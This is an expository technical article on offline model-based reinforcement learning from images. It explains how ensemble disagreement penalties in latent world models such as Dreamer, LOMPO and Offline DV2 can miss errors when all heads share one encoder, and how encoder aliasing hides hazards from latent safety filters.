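# Correlated errors in latent world-model ensembles that share one encoder

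## Offline learning inside a learned world model

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, the program that chooses actions, on a fixed dataset of past behaviour. Each record contains a situation, the action taken, the reward that followed and the next situation. The policy tries no actions of its own during training. This suits fields such as robotics, driving and medicine, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous and large datasets already exist.

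One family of methods first fits a world model, a neural network that predicts what follows from an action, to the dataset and then trains the policy inside it. If the data are camera images, an encoder compresses each image into a vector, called the latent, and the model predicts latents instead of images. Predictions go wrong in situations that the data do not cover, so many of these methods train several copies of the prediction step, called an ensemble, and lower the reward wherever the copies' predictions differ. However, the copies usually share a single encoder, so an error in that encoder can affect every copy's predictions without making them differ more.

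### Model exploitation

Suppose the dataset comes from a delivery robot whose operators always slowed it down near stairs. A model fitted to these data has thousands of examples of fast driving on flat floors but none at the top of a staircase. It still returns a prediction for fast driving there, probably one that extends the pattern from flat floors, so that the robot rolls on and arrives early. Training keeps policies that earn high reward in the model, so it steers the policy more and more often towards actions the model overrates. Errors that underrate an action do limited damage because training just drops the action. A robot learning online would fall down the stairs once and add the fall to its data, but an offline learner can't collect the data needed to correct the model.

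Researchers call this model exploitation. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, measured it on simulated walking robots by training policies in a learned model with no safeguard. On three of the four robots, performance in the true environment fell quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. Training without a safeguard still often did as well as the better model-free offline methods of the time, so the damage seems to depend on how long the optimiser trains the policy in the model.

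The usual remedy is pessimism, which penalizes the policy where the model is uncertain. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the effect on a simulated ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. Without a penalty for uncertainty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. Stronger penalties lowered the reward in the model but brought it closer to the reward the policy earned in the simulator.

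Pessimism helps because a policy that wrongly trusts an unfamiliar action may wreck the robot, while one that wrongly avoids it only loses some reward. But pessimism cannot replace missing data. Kidambi and colleagues prove that when the best policy leaves the support of the dataset, in some environments every offline method must lose a certain amount of return. Their method scored about 6,000 on a simulated running robot with data from a half-trained policy, and about 2,700 with the same quantity of data from random actions.

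### The recurrent state-space model

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap et al., 2018) introduced the recurrent state-space model, the kind of world model that most of this discussion concerns. This model became the core of Dreamer, a series of agents that learn by practising in latent space. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap et al., 2019) presented the first Dreamer. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) presented the third, which handles more than 150 tasks with one set of settings.

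In the third version, the model does the following at each time step t:

- It updates a recurrent state, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), from the previous recurrent state, the previous stochastic state z and the last action a. This is a deterministic running memory.
- The transition model, p(ẑₜ | hₜ), predicts the new stochastic state before any new image arrives. This prediction is the prior.
- The encoder, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), also takes in the new image xₜ and produces a stochastic state that the observation has corrected. This is the posterior.
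- From hₜ and zₜ, which together form the latent, a reward head predicts the reward, a continue head predicts whether the episode goes on, and a decoder reconstructs the image.

The deterministic and stochastic parts of the latent each make up for a defect in the other. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies, while a purely stochastic model has trouble retaining information for more than a few steps. The 2018 design also passes all information about the observations through the encoder's sampling step, so if the encoder leaves something out of z, no later part of the model can recover it from the image.

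Training adjusts all these parts together. One loss term rewards accurate reconstruction of images, rewards and episode endings. A second pulls the prior towards the posterior, which trains the transition model to predict. A third, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the posterior towards the prior, making the latents easier to predict. If minimised too far, the last two terms would favour an encoder that discards the image, since a latent that carries no information is trivial to predict. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues switch both terms off once the gap between prior and posterior falls below about 1.44 bits. The encoder therefore keeps what helps with the recorded images and rewards, but no term in the loss specifies how it should encode an image unlike any in the dataset.

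The policy, or actor, learns from imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from the latent of a recorded situation. At each step, the actor picks an action, the recurrent state updates, the transition model supplies the next stochastic state, and the reward head predicts the reward. This repeats for up to 16 steps without any new images. Another network, the critic, estimates later rewards.

| Part | Fitting the world model | Imagination | Deployment |
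|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (posterior) | Runs on every recorded image | Supplies the starting latent only | Runs on every new image |
| Recurrent state | Updates at every step | Updates at every step | Updates at every step |
| Transition model (prior) | Learns to match the posterior | Supplies each next stochastic state | Idle |
| Decoder | Provides a learning signal | Idle | Idle |
| Reward and continue heads | Learn from the records | Score the rollout | Idle |
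| Actor | Idle | Chooses actions and learns | Chooses actions |

The last column matters for safety because a deployed Dreamer agent encodes the camera image and samples an action from the actor without looking ahead. A penalty on uncertain predictions can therefore shape the policy only during training in imagination. The deployed robot does not compare predictions unless its builders add a separate monitor.

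Dreamer was designed for online learning, in which the agent collects new experience between rounds of training. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (Lu, Ball et al., 2022) adapts DreamerV2 to offline learning by training the world model and the policy in separate phases and adding an ensemble penalty.

Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), is an offline agent of this type that does not rely on an ensemble. It was trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play of the video game Minecraft and was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game from offline data alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 completed it in 0.7% of episodes. It replaces the recurrent network with a transformer that reads the output of one frozen image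 compressor. A training term keeps the policy cautious by holding it close to a frozen copy trained to imitate the recorded players.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the predictor lacks data (epistemic uncertainty). More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. For example, the next roll of a fair die stays unpredictable after a million rolls. Epistemic uncertainty drives model exploitation. A model trained on many examples of a slippery floor can predict the odds of a skid correctly, and a policy can take those odds into account. But if the training data includes no such floor, the model may predict dry grip, and the policy can learn to rely on that error.

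A single network gives little warning of this. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed a method that takes less computation than fuller Bayesian treatments. It trains several networks on the same task, five by default, and measures how much their outputs differ. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different order. Near the training data, the outputs are similar because all the networks have to fit the same targets. Far from the data, there are no targets to fit, so each output depends on that network's initial weights and training order. The outputs tend to differ more there, which makes their spread a signal of missing data.

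If each network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ², the variance of the combined prediction is the average of the σ² values plus the variance of the means. The average represents the predicted noise in the world, and the variance of the means represents epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict 3 and 5, each with variance 1, the combined variance is 2, with 1 from predicted noise and 1 from disagreement.

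Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and shuffled data gave the networks in an ensemble enough variety. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, an older technique, made results worse, partly because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points along a cubic curve, combining networks improved the uncertainty estimates most in regions far from the points. This result is empirical. The training method doesn't force the networks to disagree, and networks with the same architecture, data and inputs can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also cite a result on random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, in which the error bound depends on how strongly the members' predictions correlate.

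### MOPO's penalty and its guarantee

*MOPO* (2020), short for *Model-based Offline Policy Optimization*, gave pessimism a precise form. The policy trains in the learned model, but on a penalised reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here s is the current state, a the action and r the ordinary reward. The function u estimates how wrong the model may be about what follows from s and a, and λ sets the price of that uncertainty. The guarantee holds if u is admissible, which means large enough everywhere. With λ set to 1, Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, write the condition as:

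u(s, a) ≥ r_max/(1 − γ) · D_TV(T(s, a), T̂(s, a))

T(s, a) is the true probability distribution over next states, and T̂(s, a) is the model's. The total variation distance between them, D_TV, is zero when they coincide and largest when they have no outcome in common. The largest possible reward in one step is r_max. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the total discounted future reward from any state is at most r_max/(1 − γ). The right-hand side therefore limits the error in value that one wrong prediction can cause.

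*MOPO* divides the quantities differently. It requires only that u be at least D_TV and puts the constant into the penalty coefficient, λ = γ·r_max/(1 − γ). The extra γ appears because a wrong next state affects rewards only from the next step onwards. The paper also defines D_TV using functions bounded by 1, so the distance ranges from 0 to 2 rather than the 0 to 1 used in many textbooks.

In the proof, let G(s, a) be the model's error in value, which is the next state's mean true value under the model's predictions minus its mean true value under the real dynamics. First, a policy's return in the model exceeds its true return by exactly γ times the discounted sum of G along the policy's rollouts in the model, so the true return is at least the discounted sum of r − γ|G| along those rollouts. Second, no state's value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), so |G| is at most that amount times D_TV. Third,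 if u is admissible, the penalty λu is at least γ|G| at every step, so every policy's true return is at least its penalised return in the model.

A second guarantee concerns the policy π̂ that scores best under the penalised reward. Write η(π) for the true return of any policy π, and ε(π) for the discounted sum of u that π is expected to meet in the model. Then:

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λ·ε(π), for every policy π

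The uncertainty counts twice because the penalty lowers π's score once, and the model may also underestimate π's return by the same amount. One choice of π is the policy that collected the data. If the model is accurate and u is small wherever that policy goes, the learned policy is at most slightly worse than it.

The bound penalizes even small model errors heavily. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997 and a largest reward of 1, λ is about 332, so an error of 0.01 in D_TV adds a penalty of 3.3, more than three times the largest single-step reward. Reviewers also raised the bound's looseness, according to the NeurIPS meta-review of *MOPO* (2020).

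The learner cannot compute an admissible u, because D_TV depends on the true transitions, which the learner does not have. In its experiments, *MOPO* used the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicted, but no theorem shows that this choice is admissible. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes it as an aleatoric measure and credits later work with adding other ensemble measures to the method. Ensemble disagreement has since become the standard interpretation of u. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes u in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic uncertainty estimated from this disagreement.

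The gap between the theorem and practice has not been closed. *WOMBET* (2026), which transfers experience between tasks, derives a lower bound on return by assuming that ensemble uncertainty exceeds the model's error for every state and action. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that penalties based on uncertainty often degrade performance when the estimate is inaccurate.

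Kidambi and colleagues' method, MOReL, replaces the sliding penalty with a hard cut-off. The model sends the policy to a terminal state with a large negative reward when the largest gap between two members' predictions exceeds a threshold. In their tests, the return in this pessimistic model never rose far above the true return, so disagreement can work in practice even without a proof that it is large enough.

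Those tests used compact descriptions of a robot's body, which every ensemble member read directly. Kidambi and colleagues note that detecting unknown situations depends on having enough nearby data and on the quality of the representation. With camera images, the representation is itself learned. Rafailov and colleagues extend MOPO's guarantee to latents in their method LOMPO, assuming that the latent and the action are enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) observe that later work has often assumed that ensemble uncertainty is as informative about latents as about body states. What happens to the guarantee when all ensemble members share one encoder?

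## Ensemble heads on one encoder and the disagreement penalty

Researchers first used disagreement among heads on one encoder as a reward, and only later as a penalty. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) presented Plan2Explore, an online agent that explores without task reward and learns its tasks afterwards. It seeks out situations where its predictions differ most, because new data should improve the model most there. Offline agents compute much the same quantity but subtract it from the reward.

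### Disagreement as a reward for exploring

Plan2Explore adds five small networks to a Dreamer-style world model. Each network reads the current latent s and an action a, and predicts the encoder's features for the next image, a vector of 1,024 numbers. If μₖ is the prediction of head k and μ̄ is the average over all K heads, the disagreement is:

D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²

If the five heads predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one feature, D is 0.005. If they predict 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the average is the same but D is 0.625. The exploring policy trains in imagination with 10,000 times D as its reward.

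D can fall to zero even when randomness in the world makes the next image unpredictable. If a feature of that image is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a head trained on squared error learns to predict 0.5. With enough examples, all five heads make this prediction and no longer disagree.

Sekar and colleagues connect D to information theory. Let w stand for the heads' weights and e′ for the features of the next image. The information that e′ would provide about w is:

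I(e′; w | s, a) = H(e′ | s, a) − H(e′ | w, s, a)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next features, and the second is the noise that would remain even if we knew the right weights. Plan2Explore gives every head the same fixed noise level, so the second term is constant and only the first matters. The first term grows as the heads' predictions move apart, but it has no simple formula, so the agent uses D in its place.

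This derivation treats only the heads' weights as unknown. The encoder supplies both the latent that the heads take as input and the features they are trained to predict, and the formula takes both as given. D therefore measures uncertainty about what follows from a given latent and action, but not about whether the latent describes the situation correctly.

Computing D requires no new image, so the agent can evaluate it at every step of an imagined rollout and plan towards unfamiliar situations several steps away. On a simulated running task, a variant that could look only one step beyond the recorded data scored 9, compared with 784 for the full method. Over 20 control tasks, policies trained in Plan2Explore's world model averaged 564 points out of 1,000. The average was 342 when the data came from random actions and 695 for a Dreamer agent that received task rewards throughout. On a difficult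 finger-turning task, however, random data gave a higher score than Plan2Explore, 464 compared with 271.

So heads on one encoder can provide a useful signal of missing data, at least online. An exploring agent also keeps collecting images and retraining its encoder on them, so it may correct a poor latent. An offline agent that subtracts the same signal as a penalty can't collect new images to make that correction.

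### How LOMPO computes its penalty

LOMPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses a recurrent state-space model with several transition models instead of one. It works as follows:

1. As in Dreamer, one encoder compresses each recorded image and one recurrent network keeps the running memory.
2. A single inference distribution, q, supplies the posterior from the two.
3. K transition heads, each with its own weights, predict the stochastic part without the image. They read the memory, the previous stochastic state and the previous action.
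4. At each time step of training, the algorithm draws one head at random and reduces the gap between its prediction and q.
5. In imagination, every head proposes a next latent and the algorithm picks one of the proposals at random. The reward for the step is the average reward predicted for the K proposals, minus λu.
6. The actor and critic train on equal amounts of recorded data, which the encoder has turned into latents, and imagined data with the penalised reward.

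The penalty u is the variance of the heads' log-likelihoods:

u(sₜ, aₜ) = Varᵢ [ log T̂ᵢ(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ]

T̂ᵢ is the probability density that head i gives to the latent the algorithm picked. Suppose two heads each predict a single number with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 2. If the algorithm picks 0, the log-likelihoods are about −0.92 and −2.92, and their variance is 1. If it picks 1, the log-likelihoods are equal and the penalty is zero. The penalty from a single draw can therefore be zero even when the heads disagree, although the average over many draws stays above zero.

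This penalty also depends on how much noise the heads predict. Two heads with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0 and 0.2, receive the same penalty as the pair above, because their centres are just as far apart relative to the noise. Rafailov and colleagues chose the measure because it reflects differences in the heads' variances as well as their means.

They give two reasons for keeping all heads in one latent space. The first is that the predictions have to be comparable. The coordinates of a latent are arbitrary, so one encoder might store a robot's speed in a single coordinate while another spreads it over twenty. Subtracting one encoder's latent from the other's would reveal little about whether the two models predict different speeds. The second is that an ensemble of models that predict whole images needs a great deal of memory and computation, whereas drawing one small head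 per step needs about as much as training a single model.

The heads share a recurrent memory as well as an encoder. Ensembles for compact body states usually share no layers. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), for instance, trains 128 separate networks from different random weights and keeps those that predict held-out data best. Each network computes the next state and reward directly from the current state and action.

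LOMPO's version of *MOPO*'s bound compares returns in the true and learned latent processes, so it has no term for encoder errors. It assumes that the current latent state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, which makes the latent space a Markov decision process. If the delivery robot's latent state omits the staircase, this assumption fails because the outcome of driving forward depends on something outside the latent state.

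### What the comparison without a penalty isolates

Rafailov and colleagues tested LOMPO on four simulated tasks: a walking robot, a robotic claw turning a valve, a robotic hand flipping a pen (Adroit Pen) and an arm opening a door (Door Open). They mainly compared it with a method that also trains its policy in latent rollouts but subtracts no penalty. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each cell gives LOMPO's score, then the score without a penalty.

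| Task | Medium-replay data | Medium-expert data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 74.9 / 44.7 | 91.7 / 76.3 | 75.8 / 24.5 |
| Claw | 71.8 / 72.4 | 100.4 / 96.2 | 99.2 / 90.8 |
| Adroit Pen | 82.8 / 5.2 | 94.6 / 0.0 | 96.1 / 0.2 |
| Door Open | not tested | 95.7 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Medium-replay data come from an agent's training until it reaches about half of expert performance, and medium-expert data come from the later part of its training. Expert data come from the fully trained agent, which still chooses actions with some randomness.

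The model succeeded on Adroit Pen only with the penalty, but the penalty made hardly any difference on the claw. In both tasks the model received joint readings as well as images, while for the walker and the door it received only images.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested LOMPO on a real robot arm, which had to find the handle of an open drawer on a cluttered desk and push the drawer shut. They reused 1,000 recorded trajectories from an earlier project and trained a classifier on 200 labelled images to supply the reward. LOMPO's policy reached the handle and pushed the drawer in 24 of 25 trials, and closed it fully in 19 (76%). The method without a penalty never succeeded. The researchers suspect that the classifier caused some of LOMPO's failures by misclassifying a slightly open drawer as closed.

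On Door Open with expert data, LOMPO scored 0.0, while behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scored 97.4. Rafailov and colleagues attribute LOMPO's failure to the difficulty of learning a dynamics model from narrow data. But *COMBO* (2021) reached a 96.7% success rate with expert data on the same kind of door task, training in the same type of latent model. *COMBO* trains its critic to give lower values to situations and actions from the model's rollouts than to recorded ones, instead of estimating uncertainty. A latent model trained on narrow data can therefore support a good policy, and LOMPO's failure may have more to do with its form of pessimism.

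It is harder to determine how much of LOMPO's advantage comes from penalizing disagreement. Rafailov and colleagues describe the method without a penalty in a single sentence and do not specify whether it kept the K heads and the random choice among them. If it had only one head, the comparison changed both the penalty and the number of heads. The advantage also varies with the data. When *COMBO* repeated the comparison on new walker datasets, LOMPO scored slightly lower than the method without a penalty on medium-quality data (60.2 against 61.7) but much higher on expert data (55.6 against 13.2).

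*MOPO* ran a cleaner experiment on compact body states, changing only the penalty. Ensemble disagreement and *MOPO*'s own measure, the predicted standard deviation, did about equally well on the standard benchmark, and both did much better than no penalty. On tasks that required behaviour unlike that in the recorded data, disagreement did worse than the predicted standard deviation. Penalising the model's true error, which only a simulator can supply, did slightly better than most alternatives.

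Even a clean comparison like this doesn't show why the penalty helps. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point to a cause of failure other than model error. Offline methods usually keep imagined rollouts short, so some states occur only at the end of a rollout. Training never corrects the critic's values for these states, but uses them to update the values of earlier states. The policy then learns to reach the final states that the critic overestimates, and the estimated values grow without limit.

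To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which removes both the model error and the penalty. If model error were the main problem, scores should rise. Instead, with medium-quality data, a leading method's score fell from 107 to 17 on a hopping robot and from 88 to 7 on a walking one. On a running robot it barely changed. Disagreement tends to be larger far from the data, where most of these end states also lie, so a penalty can stop the runaway values without accurately measuring model error.

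These tests used body states, but LOMPO's critic also learns from rollouts of limited length, so the same effect could explain part of LOMPO's advantage. Runaway values would produce the near-zero scores on Adroit Pen and Door Open, but so would exploitation of model errors. Deciding between the explanations requires checking whether disagreement is high where the model is wrong.

### Offline DV2 on diverse and narrow data

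Lu and colleagues took the ensemble design of Plan2Explore for their own method, Offline DV2, and reversed its sign:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ*(s, a))²

Here μₖ is the prediction of head k and μ* is the average over the seven heads. The heads predict only the stochastic part of the next latent, and the penalty sums the squared distances of their predictions from the average. Unlike LOMPO's penalty, it does not weigh those distances against the noise that the heads predict. The heads also share more than LOMPO's do, because each takes only the recurrent state hₜ as input and so receives the action through the shared recurrent network.

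The same researchers built V-D4RL, a benchmark of image datasets from three simulated robots. The random datasets record random actions, and the mixed datasets record an agent's training history up to medium skill. The medium and expert datasets each come from a single fixed policy, and the medium-expert datasets combine the two. Most datasets contain 100,000 time steps. The table gives average scores out of 100 on two of the robots.

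| Data | Walker: Offline DV2 | Walker: LOMPO | Walker: cloning | Cheetah: Offline DV2 | Cheetah: LOMPO | Cheetah: cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.7 | 21.9 | 2.0 | 31.7 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 56.5 | 34.7 | 16.5 | 61.6 | 36.3 | 25.0 |
| Medium | 34.1 | 43.4 | 40.9 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 51.6 |
| Medium-expert | 43.9 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 57.5 |
| Expert | 4.8 | 5.3 | 91.5 | 10.9 | 14.0 | 67.4 |

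Offline DV2 was the best of five methods on the random and mixed data. On expert data both penalised world models did badly, even though the recordings averaged 97 for the walker and 89 for the cheetah. On the third robot, a humanoid, neither scored above 0.2 with any dataset.

Five times as much expert data raised Offline DV2's score only from 4.8 to 7.1 on the walker and from 10.9 to 11.3 on the cheetah. The same increase in random data raised the walker score from 28.7 to 49.9. More recordings of nearly perfect walking add little information about what happens after a stumble, and a policy still in training will stumble often in imagined rollouts.

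Differences in variety also explain why LOMPO scored 75.8 on its own expert walker data but 5.3 on V-D4RL's. LOMPO's expert recordings included far more imperfect walking. Lu and colleagues found that the standard deviation of episode returns was 82 in LOMPO's dataset and 12 in their own, V-D4RL.

They also examined the penalty directly. They took 1,024 situations from the walker's random dataset, most of which consists of failed attempts to walk, and computed the average penalty under models trained on each of the five datasets:

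| Data used to train the model | Average penalty on random-policy situations |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.223 |
| Mixed | 0.226 |
| Medium | 0.341 |
| Medium-expert | 0.338 |
| Expert | 0.262 |

The expert data are the least like these situations, so the model trained on them should have produced the largest penalty. But its penalty was only 17% higher than that of the model trained on random data, and it varied less across situations than any other model's. This is direct evidence that disagreement can stay low on unfamiliar inputs.

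The reason the penalty stayed low is less clear. Lu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble loses information by predicting only the stochastic part of the latent. The same numbers could arise if an encoder trained on good walking gave fallen and upright robots similar latents. Each model also has its own latent space, with its own scale, so a penalty of 0.262 in one need not mean less uncertainty than 0.341 in another. A fairer test would compare each model's penalty on unfamiliar situations with its penalty on its own training data.

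*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different type of latent. Its encoder summarises recorded data from a whole task, such as hopping with a certain friction, and an ensemble of decoders takes the summary as input. The decoders disagreed thirteen times as much on tasks outside the training range as on familiar tasks in one environment, and four times as much in another. In the first environment, disagreement on familiar tasks fell by a factor of seven to eight during training but stayed high on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement between heads that share a latent can therefore be a strong sign that a task is unfamiliar, provided that the encoder places new tasks away from familiar ones in the latent space. The encoder in these experiments used data from simulated robots rather than camera images.

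Results on rollout length suggest that Offline DV2's penalty misses some errors. Its rollouts are five steps long, while the original DreamerV2's are fifteen. Using fifteen steps in Offline DV2 lowered the average score by about 16%, and lowered the walker's score on random data from 28.7 to 16.9. Lu and colleagues believe that longer rollouts let the policy exploit the model despite the penalty.

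### Visual distractions

V-D4RL also tests trained policies on the same tasks with altered visual features, such as backgrounds and colours. Lu and colleagues used three levels of severity, with distractions that had not appeared in the data. Offline DV2, trained on undistorted random data for the walker, scored 28.7 on the original images, and 20.0, 15.1 and 10.7 under low, moderate and high levels of unseen distraction. A method without a world model, tested on the cheetah, fell from 79.1 to about 1 at every level.

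The researchers decoded the latents to see what they contained. Many of the reconstructions showed the walker in the correct pose but with the background and colours of the training data. The encoder had kept the pose and dropped the unfamiliar scenery, so the policy received latents much like those it had trained on.

That is helpful when the novelty is irrelevant to the task. New wallpaper, for example, should not change how a robot walks, and a penalty that rose with every change of scenery would make the robot needlessly cautious. But the reconstruction loss gives the encoder no information about which unfamiliar features are harmless. The tests measured the policy's score, not the heads' disagreement, and none of the distractions was dangerous.

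Training on several distractions did not reliably help. Training with half of the data under severe distraction gave a score of 6.0 on unseen distractions, lower than the 10.7 from undistorted data alone. In one model trained on two distractions, the reconstructed image switched between the two familiar appearances mid-episode, and the robot's pose became confused. The unfamiliar scene's latents belonged partly to one set of training images and partly to the other.

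### RWM-U on walking robots

Heads on a shared base have also worked for legged robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) introduced RWM-U, which attaches five prediction heads to one recurrent network. The network takes the last 32 time steps as input, and each head predicts a mean and a variance for the next observation. The penalty is the variance of the five means. Policies train in imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement.

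Li and colleagues varied only the strength of the penalty, which makes this a better test of the penalty than LOMPO's comparison. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in imagination but fell or collided under the real dynamics. With λ at 2 or above, the robots mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. With λ at 1, both a four-legged ANYmal D and a humanoid Unitree G1 walked stably.

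The heads' disagreement also rose with the model's prediction error during a rollout. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because both tend to grow the longer a model predicts from its own earlier predictions. It indicates that disagreement increases with accumulated error, but does not test whether it would also increase in response to a new kind of obstacle.

On the real ANYmal D, a policy trained only on simulated data scored 0.82, slightly above the 0.79 of the policy that had collected the data. Replacing a fifth of the simulated data with about an hour of real recordings raised the score to 0.91, which beat a carefully tuned policy trained online in simulation (0.88). When real recordings made up 60% of the data, the score dropped to 0.59 despite the penalty. Li and colleagues explain that the real recordings contained too few risky movements and failures for the model to learn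 what a fall looks like.

RWM-U reads the robot's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, and the position, velocity and torque of each joint. These inputs total 45 numbers for the ANYmal D and 96 for the humanoid. The heads predict these same physical quantities, and there is no image encoder, so their targets do not depend on what an encoder has learned to keep. Because there is also no camera, a staircase in front of the robot does not change the inputs until a foot reaches it.

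## Encoder aliasing, or different situations with the same latent

Encoder aliasing occurs when an encoder gives the same or nearly the same latent to situations that differ in a way that matters. For example, the delivery robot's encoder might map the top of a staircase and a stretch of flat corridor to one vector. The policy, the reward head and every ensemble head would then treat the two places alike.

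To define this exactly, let x be the true state of the world. The sensors turn x into an observation g(x), such as a camera image, and the encoder E turns the observation into a latent. The whole map from states to latents is Φ(x) = E(g(x)). The fiber of a latent z is the set of all states that Φ sends to z:

Φ⁻¹(z) = {x : Φ(x) = z}

If the encoder also reads a memory of past images, as Dreamer's does, x has to include that history.

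In exact aliasing, the encoder maps two states with an important difference to the same latent. This is rare in neural encoders because their outputs are real numbers, which seldom coincide. In approximate aliasing, which is more common, the two latents differ by too little for later networks to rely on the difference. If noise can shift every latent by up to m, it can push two latents that are 2m apart onto the same point. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) likewise finds that an encoder must keep latents sufficiently far apart, not just distinct, for the model to stay accurate under disturbances.

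Aliasing can come from the sensors, the encoder or the choice of training data. The table distinguishes these sources from two other things an encoder can do.

| Case | Delivery robot example | What would separate the situations |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors never recorded the difference | The camera cannot see whether the parcel is heavy | Another sensor, or a longer history |
| The encoder discarded a visible difference | A low step covers a few pixels, and the latent omits it | A different encoder or training loss |
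| The difference never occurred in training | No recorded image contains a staircase | New data, or an encoder that already responds to unfamiliar images |
| Total collapse | Every image gets the same latent | A loss that keeps latents spread out |
| Harmless merging | Two wallpapers get the same latent | Nothing, since the robot should drive the same way |

An encoder can recover only what the sensors recorded, so two states that produce identical observations get identical latents however good the encoder is. Earlier observations sometimes distinguish such states. For example, two places in a maze can look the same in a single image, as *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (2025) points out, but the images leading up to them differ.

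### When merging is harmless

Encoders exist to compress, so most merging of states is intentional. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) sets the strictest standard, calling a world model faithful only if no two states share a latent. Control rarely requires this. A looser standard, bisimulation, treats states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and behave the same way under every action (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

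Even bisimulation can merge too many situations, because it depends on what the reward measures. If the delivery robot's reward counts only parcels, passing close to a child doesn't reduce the reward, and the encoder may leave the child out of the latent. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that when a feature is irrelevant to reward, that is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

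Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure the harm in terms of safety itself. Let h(x) say how safe state x is, with negative values for unsafe states, and let R be the set of states that the system can reach. Choose one reference state x_z on each fiber. The fiber defect is the largest drop in safety from that reference to any other reachable state on the fiber:

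D(z) = sup { h(x_z) − h(x) : x ∈ Φ⁻¹(z) ∩ R }

Suppose h is the robot's distance in metres from the nearest stair edge, minus a half-metre margin. If a fiber contains a corridor with h = 4, taken as the reference, and a spot near the edge with h = −0.3, the fiber's defect is at least 4.3. If h is constant along the fiber, the defect is zero and merging those states loses no information about h.

A large defect can exist alongside a perfect latent model. Mootz and colleagues show this with a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track extending two metres to each side. Their encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, these two numbers and the applied force fully determine how the pole moves, so a latent model can predict every next latent exactly. Two runs started with the same tilt, but one cart was at rest at the centre and the other was moving, 1.5 metres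 off centre. The runs produced identical latents and forces throughout, yet the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8. A monitor that reads only latents and actions could not have distinguished the two runs.

The same researchers then trained 60 small encoders on the cart's true state. For half of them, an extra loss term required the cart's position to be readable from the latent. This term cut the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032, on a scale where h falls from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at either end. The latent model's prediction error did not reflect this improvement. It was slightly higher on average for the encoders that kept the position (1.29 against 0.96), though the gap could be due to chance. The cart stayed on the track during testing with all but one of the 60 encoders, so a large defect does not make an accident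 likely under every policy, but it does mean that an accident cannot be ruled out from the latent.

### Differences the sensors never recorded

Some hazards are barely visible in a camera image. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied how such hazards defeat a latent safety filter, a monitor that uses the latent to predict which actions are unsafe and replaces them. They distinguish an estimation gap, in which the observations do not show whether the system is breaking a safety limit now, from a prediction gap, in which a failure is visible once it has happened but cannot be predicted from earlier observations.

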